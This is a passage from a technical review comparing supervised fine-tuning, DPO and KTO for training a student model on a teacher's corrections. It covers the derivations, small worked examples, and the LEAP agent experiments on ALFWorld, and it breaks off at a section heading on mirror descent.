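# Preference optimisation versus supervised fine-tuning for distilling a teacher into a student: DPO, KTO and the mirror-descent view

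## Three ways to train a student on a teacher's corrections

Pretraining on huge amounts of text teaches a large language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Post-training then fits the model to particular work, such as answering questions or writing code. Distillation is a form of post-training in which a student model trains on material from a teacher, which may be a stronger model or a person. Often the teacher writes complete answers for the student to copy. The teacher can also improve answers the student has written.

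A correction provides two texts, the original and the improved version, whereas a model answer provides only one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the improved text and ignores the original. Preference optimisation uses the information that the improved text is better than the original. Its two best-known losses (a loss is the quantity that training minimises) are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). Many studies have compared these three methods, with conflicting results, partly because they often change the data, teacher or tuning along with the loss.

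### Data, policies and distances

Each example consists of a prompt x, the student's original output y, and the teacher's corrected output y′. If x asks for a function that returns the median of a list, y might return the middle element without sorting the list first, and y′ might be the same function with the sort added. Most of the tokens in y′ would then come from y.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. As a distribution over answers, the model is called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to answer y given prompt x. The policy being trained is written π_θ, where θ denotes its parameters.

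Text is on-policy when the student samples it from its current policy, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else, including an older copy of the student. The original y is on-policy when sampled but becomes increasingly off-policy as training changes the student. The corrected y′ is off-policy from the start, though a light correction stays close to something the student might have written. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, KTO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, using each method once on fresh samples from the model itself and once on fixed data from elsewhere. With the same loss function, training on fresh samples gave win rates on instruction-following 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on the fixed data.

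The last preliminary is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum over all answers. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and the order of the two matters. Suppose a teacher gives each of two good answers half the time, while a student gives the first with probability 0.99 and the second with 0.01. The forward divergence, KL(teacher‖student), is 1.61. The reverse divergence, KL(student‖teacher), is only 0.64. The forward version weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so it is large wherever the student nearly omits something that the teacher often says. The reverse version weights by the student's probability, so a student that settles on one good answer scores tolerably well. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview,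 uses the customary labels: "mode covering" for the forward divergence and "mode seeking" for the reverse.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss on one correction is

L_SFT = −log π_θ(y′|x),

which is the sum, over the tokens of y′, of minus the log-probability that the student gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The original y does not appear.

Minimising this loss on sampled text amounts to minimising a forward KL divergence. Let q be the distribution that the target texts come from, and write E_q for an average over samples from q. Then

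KL(q‖π_θ) = E_q[log q(y′|x)] − E_q[log π_θ(y′|x)].

The first term does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average SFT loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument token by token. It describes SFT as off-policy distillation with sampled tokens, because at each position the student learns from the one token the teacher sampled, not from the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary.

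When the teacher revises the student's draft y, q is the distribution of the revised texts, and SFT pulls the student toward it. This distribution keeps most of the student's own habits if the teacher edits lightly, but is close to that of the teacher's unaided answers if the teacher rewrites everything. "SFT on corrections" can therefore mean rather different things in different experiments.

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the derivative of the SFT loss with respect to each logit as the option's probability, minus one if the option is the target. Training steps against this gradient, so the target's logit rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit falls in proportion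 to its own probability. These changes shrink toward zero as the target's probability approaches one.

SFT has two known weaknesses. One is that the student learns to continue the teacher's text but must continue its own in use, so an early mistake can lead to contexts it hasn't trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the text and the teacher score each token, which amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence, as Liu and colleagues explain. Training on corrections reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the prefix is the student's own only up to the first edit.

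The other weakness is that nothing in the SFT loss keeps the student close to its starting point. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) start from an imitation objective that does include a KL penalty toward the base model. When they use total variation as the divergence between expert and student, the objective reduces to the SFT loss plus a term in the base model's log-probabilities. That term doesn't depend on the student, so it drops out of the gradient and the penalty has no effect. They compensated with a smaller learning rate in the SFT stage. In the largest gain on instruction-following tests, the win rate after a subsequent DPO stage rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. A careful learning rate therefore partly does for SFT what an explicit penalty does for DPO, and researchers who compare the two with SFT at its usual rate may blame the loss for a problem caused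 by the tuning.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first use people's comparisons of answers to fit a reward model r(x, y) that scores answers. They then train the policy to earn high scores without moving far from a frozen reference policy π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a single loss on pairs of answers can replace both stages.

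Their starting point is the older procedure's objective. For each prompt, choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution, and Murphy gives the shortest route to it. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average, over answers from π, of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

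π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_r. So the best policy is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the whole rescaled. (The divergence here is a reverse one, from the student to the reweighted reference, where SFT has a forward one from the text source to the student.)

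To see what β does, suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first has reward 1 and the others 0. The best policy gives the first answer probability 0.23 with β = 1, 0.45 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. In all three cases the second answer remains twice as likely as the third, because their rewards are equal. When π_ref is the previous round's model rather than the initial one, the objective has the form of an online mirror descent step, a rule for repeated decisions in which each new decision responds to the latest feedback while staying near the last one.

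The formula for π_r also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which any policy defines together with a reference. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The second term can't be computed in practice because it requires a sum over all possible texts.

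The nuisance disappears with the help of the Bradley-Terry model, a description of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y′ to y as σ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between rewards enters, and both answers share the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. Writing ρ(y) for the log-ratio log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and taking minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed preference, gives the loss:

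L_DPO = −log σ( βρ(y′) − βρ(y) ).

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. A gradient step raises log π_θ(y′|x) and lowers log π_θ(y|x) with the same weight, β · σ( βρ(y) − βρ(y′) ). This weight is β/2 at the start, near β when the student's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and near zero once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that omitting this weight could make the model degenerate.

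Corrections fit this derivation imperfectly. The original recipe samples both answers from the reference policy and asks people to choose between them. With corrections, the student wrote y, so the natural reference is the student as it was at that moment, but y′ comes from the teacher. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse answer, whereas a correction gives a single judgement, that y′ is better. When a pair is only ever judged one way, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap. How far the student moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

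A low DPO loss also doesn't determine how the probability is distributed across answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers, whose reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a single pair in which the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, even though the preferred answer has become less likely and most of the probability is on the third answer, which nobody judged. By contrast, the SFT loss is zero only when the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.

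Rafailov and colleagues also ran an early comparison of preference training with imitation. They took a model that already summarised forum posts and trained it further, either with DPO on pairs of summaries or with SFT on the preferred summary of each pair. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge, while SFT did not improve much on the starting model. The preferred summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, so SFT had little to learn from them. A teacher who improves the text gives SFT more to learn from, so showing that DPO also beats SFT on corrections would take new evidence.

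### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement with a loss on single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh illustrate the theory with a gamble that wins $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $100 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is $60, yet most people would give it up for far less. Prospect theory accounts for this with a value function, which measures an outcome z against a reference point z0:

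v(z) = (z − z0)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z0 − z)^α for losses.

The median values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments are α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Each extra dollar of gain adds slightly less value than the one before, and a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. With those numbers, and without the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, the gamble is worth about $30.

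In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio ρ(y) instead of a sum of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent made optimisation numerically unstable, and replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable outputs and λ_U for undesirable ones. The loss on one output is

λ_D − λ_D · σ( β(ρ(y) − z0) ) if it is desirable,

λ_U − λ_U · σ( β(z0 − ρ(y)) ) if it is undesirable.

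The coefficient β now sets how quickly the value levels off, with much the same practical effect as in DPO.

The reference point z0 is KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the average log-ratio over all the answers that the student would itself give to the prompt. An exact figure would require sampling from the student throughout training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from material already in the batch. They match each prompt with an output that belongs to a different prompt, compute the log-ratio of that mismatched output, average over the batch, and substitute zero if the average is negative:

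ẑ0 = max( 0, (1/m) Σ log( π_θ(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i) ) ), with i ≠ j and m mismatched pairs.

All the examples in a batch share the resulting estimate, which is biased. The paper defends the bias by arguing that people also judge by the examples they have seen most recently.

The KTO paper's intuition for z0 is that a student that raises its implicit rewards for good and irrelevant text alike also raises z0, and so makes no progress. The actual mechanism is less direct. No gradient passes through z0, so training never pushes it down, and z0 only shifts the point at which an example stops counting. Even so, fixing z0 at zero in the paper's tests lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

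The reference point is also what makes pairs unnecessary. In DPO the rejected answer's implicit reward is the standard against which the loss measures the preferred one. KTO gets its standard from the batch, so each output can stand alone. A correction turns into two examples, y′ desirable and y undesirable, and either can be missing: a log may hold corrected texts whose drafts nobody kept, or drafts that a teacher rejected without rewriting. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* shows the conversion on medical dialogue. In that work (2025) the desirable examples are replies modified to be more soothing, and the undesirable ones are the doctors' original replies. (Both kinds are off-policy there, since the student wrote neither.)

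If one label is much more common than the other, adjusting the weights can compensate. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping the ratio of λ_D n_D to λ_U n_U between 1 and 4/3, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and λ_U set to 1, λ_D should be between 10 and about 13.3.

The gradient of the KTO loss raises log π_θ(y|x) for a desirable output and lowers it for an undesirable one, with weight

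λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)), where z = ρ(y) − z0

and λ is λ_D or λ_U according to the label. The product of the two logistic factors is 1/4 at z = 0 and shrinks toward zero on both sides. Here KTO parts company with DPO, which gives the most weight to the pairs that the student orders most wrongly. KTO gives little weight to a desirable output that the student has come to regard as very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as protection against wrong labels, and concede that it can also mean underfitting, because some hard examples carry correct labels and are hard for good reason.

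### One step on three answers

Suppose the student can give only three answers to a prompt: the corrected answer with probability 0.1, its original answer with probability 0.6, and some other answer with probability 0.3. Suppose also that training can set the three logits freely.

Under the rule above, SFT raises the corrected answer's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.1 and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the step's direction is (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3).

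The DPO step is the difference between two such vectors: (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3), which raises the corrected answer, minus (−0.1, +0.4, −0.3), which would raise the original. The result is (+1, −1, 0). The probabilities cancel, so the third answer's logit does not move. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so all log-ratios are zero and the vector is multiplied by β/2.

KTO with λ_D = λ_U = 1 uses the same two vectors. Both log-ratios and z0 are zero at the start, so each vector gets the same weight, β/4, and the direction is again (+1, −1, 0). Setting λ_U = 0 removes the second vector and leaves the SFT direction.

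The probabilities must still add up to one, so their changes are less obvious. The table gives each probability's initial rate of change for each direction, leaving out the overall weights.

| Loss | Logits: corrected, original, other | Probabilities: corrected, original, other |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.9, −0.6, −0.3 | +0.126, −0.144, +0.018 |
| DPO | +1, −1, 0 | +0.150, −0.300, +0.150 |
| KTO, equal weights | +1, −1, 0 | +0.150, −0.300, +0.150 |
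| KTO, λ_U = 0 | +0.9, −0.6, −0.3 | +0.126, −0.144, +0.018 |

Under SFT, seven eighths of the probability that leaves the original answer goes to the corrected one. Under DPO, only half does, and the other half goes to a third answer, on which the teacher gave no feedback. This is a defect if the third answer is also wrong, because DPO then replaces part of one error with another. But if the third answer is a good one that the teacher happened not to write, SFT needlessly limits its probability.

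After the first step, DPO keeps the direction (+1, −1, 0) for as long as this is the only pair, though with a shrinking weight, while the SFT direction changes with the probabilities. In KTO, the two outputs can end up at different distances from z0, which gives them different weights. Unequal λs make the weights differ from the first step. With λ_D = 2 and λ_U = 1, the initial direction is (+1.9, −1.6, −0.3), exactly the sum of the SFT and DPO directions. KTO's weights therefore control the balance between imitation and preference.

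With λ_U = 0, the step keeps the SFT direction but shrinks as the implicit reward grows. If the log-probability of a 200-token answer has risen by 0.1 per token, ρ is 20. With z0 at zero, the weight has then fallen to 42% of its starting value at β = 0.1, but only to 99% at β = 0.01, where KTO is hardly distinguishable from SFT with a different learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this when they trained on desirable examples alone. On GSM8K, SFT scored 1.0%, KTO with β = 0.01 scored 1.5%, and KTO with β = 0.1 scored 12.5%. The gap was much smaller when averaged over six benchmarks, where the three scored 29.7, 29.6 and 31.1 respectively.

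In a real network, answers share parameters, so their logits cannot all move independently, and a step that lowers the probability of one text can also lower that of a similar text. DPO always raises the corrected answer's probability in the three-answer case, but in practice the preferred output's probability can fall during DPO training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses this as the "squeezing effect".

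### KTO's two claims and the later evidence

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" (2024) claims that KTO can match or beat DPO without paired preference data, and that a sufficiently good base model can skip the SFT stage that normally comes first.

To test whether KTO needs pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a public set of conversations and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those in the data. KTO won 65.2% of the comparisons when trained on all outputs and 63.1% when trained on only one output per prompt, which removes every pair and 72% of the data. DPO on the full pairs won 60.0%. The 90% intervals extend nearly four points either way, so these figures are stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it is better than DPO. The gap was wider with human raters, at 72.9% for KTO on all outputs and 62.1% for DPO. In another test, on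 Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the desirable examples and adjusted the loss weights.

The KTO paper predicts that DPO will do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO will do better on the messy judgements of many different people. A single consistent teacher is closer to the first case.

Later results are mixed. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) drew the training data for DPO and KTO from one pool of candidate programs, using passing programs as good examples and failing ones as bad. The two losses differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses separately and sorted them into pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between two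 answers, and pointwise losses, which treat each answer on its own. 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with the four pairwise losses, including DPO, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, while those trained with the four pointwise losses won 13.5% to 17.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model the two groups were hard to tell apart, and on an easy summarisation task nearly every loss did well.

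KTO was not among the eight, but it is pointwise in form, so Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation would apply to it at least in part. A pointwise loss keeps pushing good answers up and bad ones down even where the student already ranks them correctly, and so uses capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together. Such shifts do not affect a pairwise loss. KTO's reference point varies by batch rather than by prompt, so it does not cancel them. This makes a modest case for DPO where pairs exist, as they always do with corrections if the drafts were kept.

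The evidence for skipping SFT came from the larger Llama models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, which did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO without SFT made their answers rambling and much longer. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that every loss they tested gained from a prior SFT stage, and that 5% to 10% of the SFT data was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data score. They did not test KTO or 30-billion-parameter models on this point, so their results do not refute the earlier finding. But skipping SFT is less useful if the stage needs so little data.

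## LEAP: agents corrected by a teacher that sees hidden information

An agent is a language model that works in steps, such as typing commands in a game or clicking through a website, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A teacher can review an agent's failed attempt and write down what it should have done at each step. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained agents on these corrections with SFT, DPO and KTO. Their method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), worked much better with SFT than with DPO, but the SFT and DPO runs also differed in ways other than the loss.

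### DAgger

LEAP builds on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In plain imitation learning, as the previous section noted for SFT, an early mistake leads the student into situations its training data doesn't cover. DAgger addresses this problem, which is called covariate shift.

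Suppose a student has a 0.01 probability of making a mistake at each step, and acts badly from its first mistake onwards. It takes 4.2 bad steps on average over 30 steps, and 15.2 over 60. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.3 and 0.6. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* that, in the worst case, the error of plain imitation grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas DAgger's grows in proportion to the number of steps.

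In each round of DAgger, the student attempts the task and the teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action it should have taken. The new labels join those from all earlier rounds, and the student trains on the whole collection. Choudhury and Sodhi write the update as

π_{i+1} = argmin_π Σ_{j=0}^{i} E_{h∼π_j} [ ℓ( teacher's answer at h, π(h) ) ],

where h is the history of observations and actions so far and π_j is the student in round j. If ℓ is minus the log-probability of the teacher's answer, this is the SFT loss. The histories are on-policy when the student produces them, and the targets are off-policy. DAgger therefore changes the data and leaves the loss alone.

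Li and colleagues tested how much that change helps agents that fix bugs in real software. At each turn they chose at random whether the student or a stronger model acted, choosing the stronger model less often over time. The stronger model labelled every turn, whichever model acted. On 466 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% after this training and 23.4% after SFT on the teacher's own successful attempts. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and 22.9%. With that many tasks, a difference must be nearly six points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so only the larger student's gain is. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student begin each attempt and an expert finish it, and concluded that agents need both expert demonstrations and on-policy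 data. Neither study included DPO or KTO.

### LEAP's training loop

Correcting a student can be harder than doing the task. If the student should be heating a mug but has put something else in the microwave, the teacher must first get the wrong object out. The teacher also may not know where the mug is. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore gave the teacher a "privileged state", which is information available during training that the student will not have when deployed.

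Their main testbed was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, with a limit of 30 actions. The student was Llama-3-8B and the teacher was GPT-4o. Training went as follows:

1. GPT-4o added a reason to each action in a set of demonstrations from 3,257 training games. The student trained on these with SFT, which gave the starting policy π_0.
2. The student played the training games, writing a reason and an action at every step.
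3. For each game the student failed, the teacher received the full record of play and the privileged state: the task, the objects needed, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions.
4. The teacher wrote an improved reason and action for every step, taking the student's earlier steps as given. Its prompt told it to offer general principles and not to reveal the hidden information.
5. The student trained on the corrections, and the cycle began again.

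In one training game, the student looked for two cellphones by opening drawers one after another. The teacher could see from the privileged state that a phone was at a desk, and it suggested trying places where phones are often found, such as desks. After training on such corrections, the student searched more sensibly for other objects in new games.

With SFT as the update, success on out-of-distribution ALFWorld games rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round, fell to 83.6% after the second and reached 91.8% after the third. GPT-4o, playing without the privileged state, also scored 65.7%. When Llama-3-8B served as its own teacher, with access to the privileged state, success reached 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two. On ALFWorld, the hidden information mattered more than the teacher's strength. That was less true on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where two rounds raised the student's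 score from 29.4 to 39.8 with itself as the teacher and to 61.8 with GPT-4o.

The conference version of the paper, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), adds a baseline that separates the effect of the hidden information from that of the corrections. The privileged teacher played the games itself, and a student was trained with SFT on those demonstrations. This student solved 42.5% of the out-of-distribution games. When it succeeded, it took 8.4 actions on average, against 10.1 for the student after one round of LEAP. But its training data contained no corrected mistakes, and it would repeatedly return to the same place or look for objects that weren't there. Both students were trained with the SFT loss, but the LEAP student's success rate was 48.5 points higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the baseline, because the LEAP student also learned from the original demonstrations.

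### The realisability gap

Privileged information can also make corrections worse. Suppose a kettle is equally likely to be on any of four burners, and the teacher always goes straight to the right one. The student's history doesn't show which burner that is, so the best it can learn is to pick each with probability 1/4. Choudhury and Sodhi measure the mismatch by summing the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities, which here gives 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Their realisability gap, ε, is this distance between the teacher and the best policy open to the student, averaged over the steps of a task in the situations reached by whichever policy makes the average largest.

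The gap appears in their performance guarantee. After N rounds, at least one of the student's policies π satisfies

J(π)/T ≥ J(π_E)/T − H · ( ε + γ(N) ).

J is the total reward over a task of T steps, and π_E is the privileged teacher. H is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. The last term, γ(N), is the update rule's average regret, which is how much worse the sequence of policies did on average than the best single policy in hindsight. More privileged information improves the teacher's performance but increases ε. The choice between SFT and DPO affects only γ(N).

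In theory, the remedy is to let the teacher use the privileged state but keep it within a KL divergence δ of the policy it would follow without that state. This keeps the gap below √(2δ). The constraint resembles the β penalty in DPO, but it applies to the teacher instead of the student. Choudhury and Sodhi had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they approximated the constraint by instructing the model not to reveal hidden information.

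The LEAP paper tested the trade-off with five teacher prompts that allowed increasing use of the privileged state, running one round of LEAP with each. Before training, the student scored 65.7%. It reached 73.1% with the first teacher, which had no privileged state, and 91.0% with the third, LEAP's usual teacher. With the fifth, which used the privileged state freely, it fell to 5.2%.

The corrections in a kettle-finding game suggest why. The third and fifth teachers both told the student to go to the same burner. The third reasoned that kettles are often found on burners, which the student could have thought of itself. The fifth gave the reason that the burner "contains the kettle". A student that imitates the fifth teacher's reasoning learns to assert locations it can't know, and in a new game it will make them up. So changing the teacher's prompt, while keeping the same loss, can determine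 whether training on corrections works.

### SFT, DPO and KTO on ALFWorld

Choudhury and Sodhi compared the losses by running one round from π_0 with each. The table gives the share of games the student solved and the average number of actions it took.

| Training | In-distribution success | Actions | Out-of-distribution success | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (π_0) | 68.6% | 16.9 | 65.7% | 18.6 |
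| DPO, β = 0.1 | 74.3% | 15.7 | 71.6% | 17.9 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 74.3% | 15.6 | 70.9% | 17.7 |
| KTO, λ_U = 0 | 87.1% | 11.6 | 88.1% | 11.7 |
| SFT | 96.4% | 10.5 | 91.0% | 11.9 |

The percentages are consistent with 140 in-distribution games and 134 out-of-distribution ones. With so few games, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points for DPO and ±3 to 5 points for SFT. DPO with β = 0.1 solved eight more games than π_0 in each set, which could be luck. SFT's lead over DPO, 31 games in distribution and 26 out of distribution, is too large to be luck. Its lead over KTO is much less certain, at 13 games in distribution and only four out of distribution. These margins also leave out variation between training runs, which the drop from 91.0% to 83.6% between two rounds of SFT suggests could amount to several points.

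Choudhury and Sodhi's explanation is that SFT is "far more aggressive" in using the corrections. SFT treats the corrected output as better than any alternative, while DPO treats it only as better than the original. To check this, they ran KTO with λ_U = 0, which makes it close to SFT. As they expected, it did nearly as well.

We can therefore conclude little about preference optimisation from the KTO result, since the student learned only from the positive examples. The comparison doesn't include a run with both weights above zero, which would have shown whether the negative examples help or hurt when the loss is otherwise the same.

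### Other differences between the runs

The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and KTO, sixty times smaller. All three made one pass over their data and used the same settings for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The low rate may partly explain why DPO barely changed the student, but it can't be the only reason, because KTO used the same rate and gained 22 points out of distribution.

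Something else has to separate DPO from KTO, and the obvious candidate is DPO's push against the original answer. But at the start of training, in the previous section's three-answer example, DPO moves the logits in the same direction as SFT on average. The example showed one DPO step moving the logits of the corrected, original and other answers in the direction (+1, −1, 0), while SFT moved them by (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3). That DPO step assumed the original was the second answer, but the original is sampled from the student, which gives the second answer with probability 0.6. With probability 0.3 it gives the third answer, and the direction is (+1, 0, −1). With probability 0.1 it gives the corrected answer, and nothing moves. The average over the three cases is (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3).

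Chen and Yuille (2026) prove in *Agentic-DPO* that, in general, the average DPO gradient at the start of training is β/2 times the SFT gradient if the rejected answer is sampled from the reference policy. LEAP's rejected answers are only roughly such samples, because its pairs come only from games the student lost. The two gradients should still point in much the same direction at first, but DPO's should be noisier because each pair subtracts the gradient of one random sample.

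Noise matters here because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. This cancels any constant factor, such as β/2, but it also means that training makes less progress per step when the gradient is noisier. DPO may not have moved the student very far in one pass at such a low learning rate. A tenfold change in β altered the result by one game out of 274, which is consistent with this explanation, because β only rescales the gradient until the student has moved some distance from its starting point. Trying a higher learning rate would have been the natural check, but Choudhury and Sodhi report only one for DPO.

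The data probably differed too. In LEAP's algorithm, SFT trains on everything collected so far, while DPO trains only on the current round's pairs. The appendix confirms that SFT used the existing dataset plus the corrections, but doesn't specify the data for KTO. In the first round, the existing dataset consists of the original demonstrations, so the SFT student also trained on examples of successful play, which may explain part of its lead. Separate runs of SFT on the corrections alone and of more SFT on the demonstrations alone would have settled this. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote that they expected preference optimisation to work "without needing to aggregate datasets", which suggests that KTO, like DPO, had only the corrections. If so, the corrections alone account for most of the improvement.

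The form of the corrections may also have hurt DPO. The ALFWorld teacher rewrote every step of a failed game, including steps where the student's action was already good. For those steps, the two outputs in a pair differ mainly in how they word the reason, so DPO lowers the probability of a good step to prefer one wording over another. The same example does little harm to SFT, which just imitates the teacher's version, also a good one. Even a pair that corrects a real mistake, such as "go to drawer 2" against "go to desk 1", does not directly discourage going to drawer 3, where a student searching the drawers in order would go next.

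The LEAP paper gives a theoretical reason to hope that preference optimisation could work without aggregating data. It claims that SFT on the aggregated data is equivalent to FTRL (follow the regularised leader), and that DPO or KTO held close to the previous policy is equivalent to online mirror descent. Both algorithms make repeated decisions, and their average regret shrinks toward zero over many rounds. Even if both equivalences hold, this guarantee predicts little about the first round, and DPO and KTO ran for only one. The results therefore can't show whether DPO would have caught up with SFT later.

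### Later work on agents

Researchers who have since used DPO on agents have usually combined it with SFT rather than compared the two. Chen and Yuille's experiments are the most similar to LEAP's, and they also show what DPO does without SFT. Chen and Yuille started with expert records of multi-step tasks. At each step they sampled four actions from the student, discarded any that matched the expert's, and used the most probable of the rest as the rejected answer. The rejected actions were on-policy, but the histories were the expert's, so the student never practised recovering from its own mistakes, as LEAP's student did.

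Their full method adds to DPO an SFT warm-up before preference training, an SFT term with weight 0.5 in the preference-training loss, and an augmentation step. The augmentation presents each example in several formats, so that the student learns to prefer the better action rather than a particular way of writing it. The table shows accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, averaged over three training runs.

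| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| SFT with augmentation | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| DPO with augmentation, no SFT term | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| DPO with SFT term, no augmentation | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Full method | 90.9% | 76.5% |
| Full method without warm-up | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the same augmentation, DPO without the SFT term finished about ten points behind SFT on both models. The order is the same as in LEAP, and the evidence is better because it comes from repeated runs. The warm-up is SFT with augmentation, so DPO alone seems to have made the student worse than it was after the warm-up. Chen and Yuille's explanation is that, without the SFT term, the expert action also loses probability while the loss pushes the rejected one down. Without the warm-up, the students' outputs were too malformed for the test to parse any of them.

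Once the SFT term was in place, the preference pairs helped. The full method beat augmented SFT by 7.5 points with the Qwen model and 4.1 with the Gemma model, although some of that gain may come from the extra training. The gain was larger on the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent has a long conversation with a simulated customer while using tools. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 21.7% of those tasks after SFT, 23.8% after augmented SFT and 41.4% with the full method.

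*SEAlign* (2025) describes a similar sequence for software agents, first SFT on successful attempts and then DPO on pairs of actions. The pairs cover only critical actions, on the reasoning that most attempts look alike and a few decisions determine whether an attempt succeeds. Applying this to LEAP would mean keeping the pairs where the teacher changed the action and dropping those where it only reworded the reason.

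## What it means to call DPO a mirror-descent step

Choudhury and Sodhi claim that SFT on the accumulated data is FTRL, and that DPO or KTO held near the previous policy is online mirror descent (OMD). If they are right, preference optimisation can do without the older corrections, because the previous policy already reflects them. The mirror-descent claim holds for an idealised DPO round, but corrections break some of the conditions it requires, and KTO doesn't fit even in the ideal case.

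### Regret, FTRL and OMD

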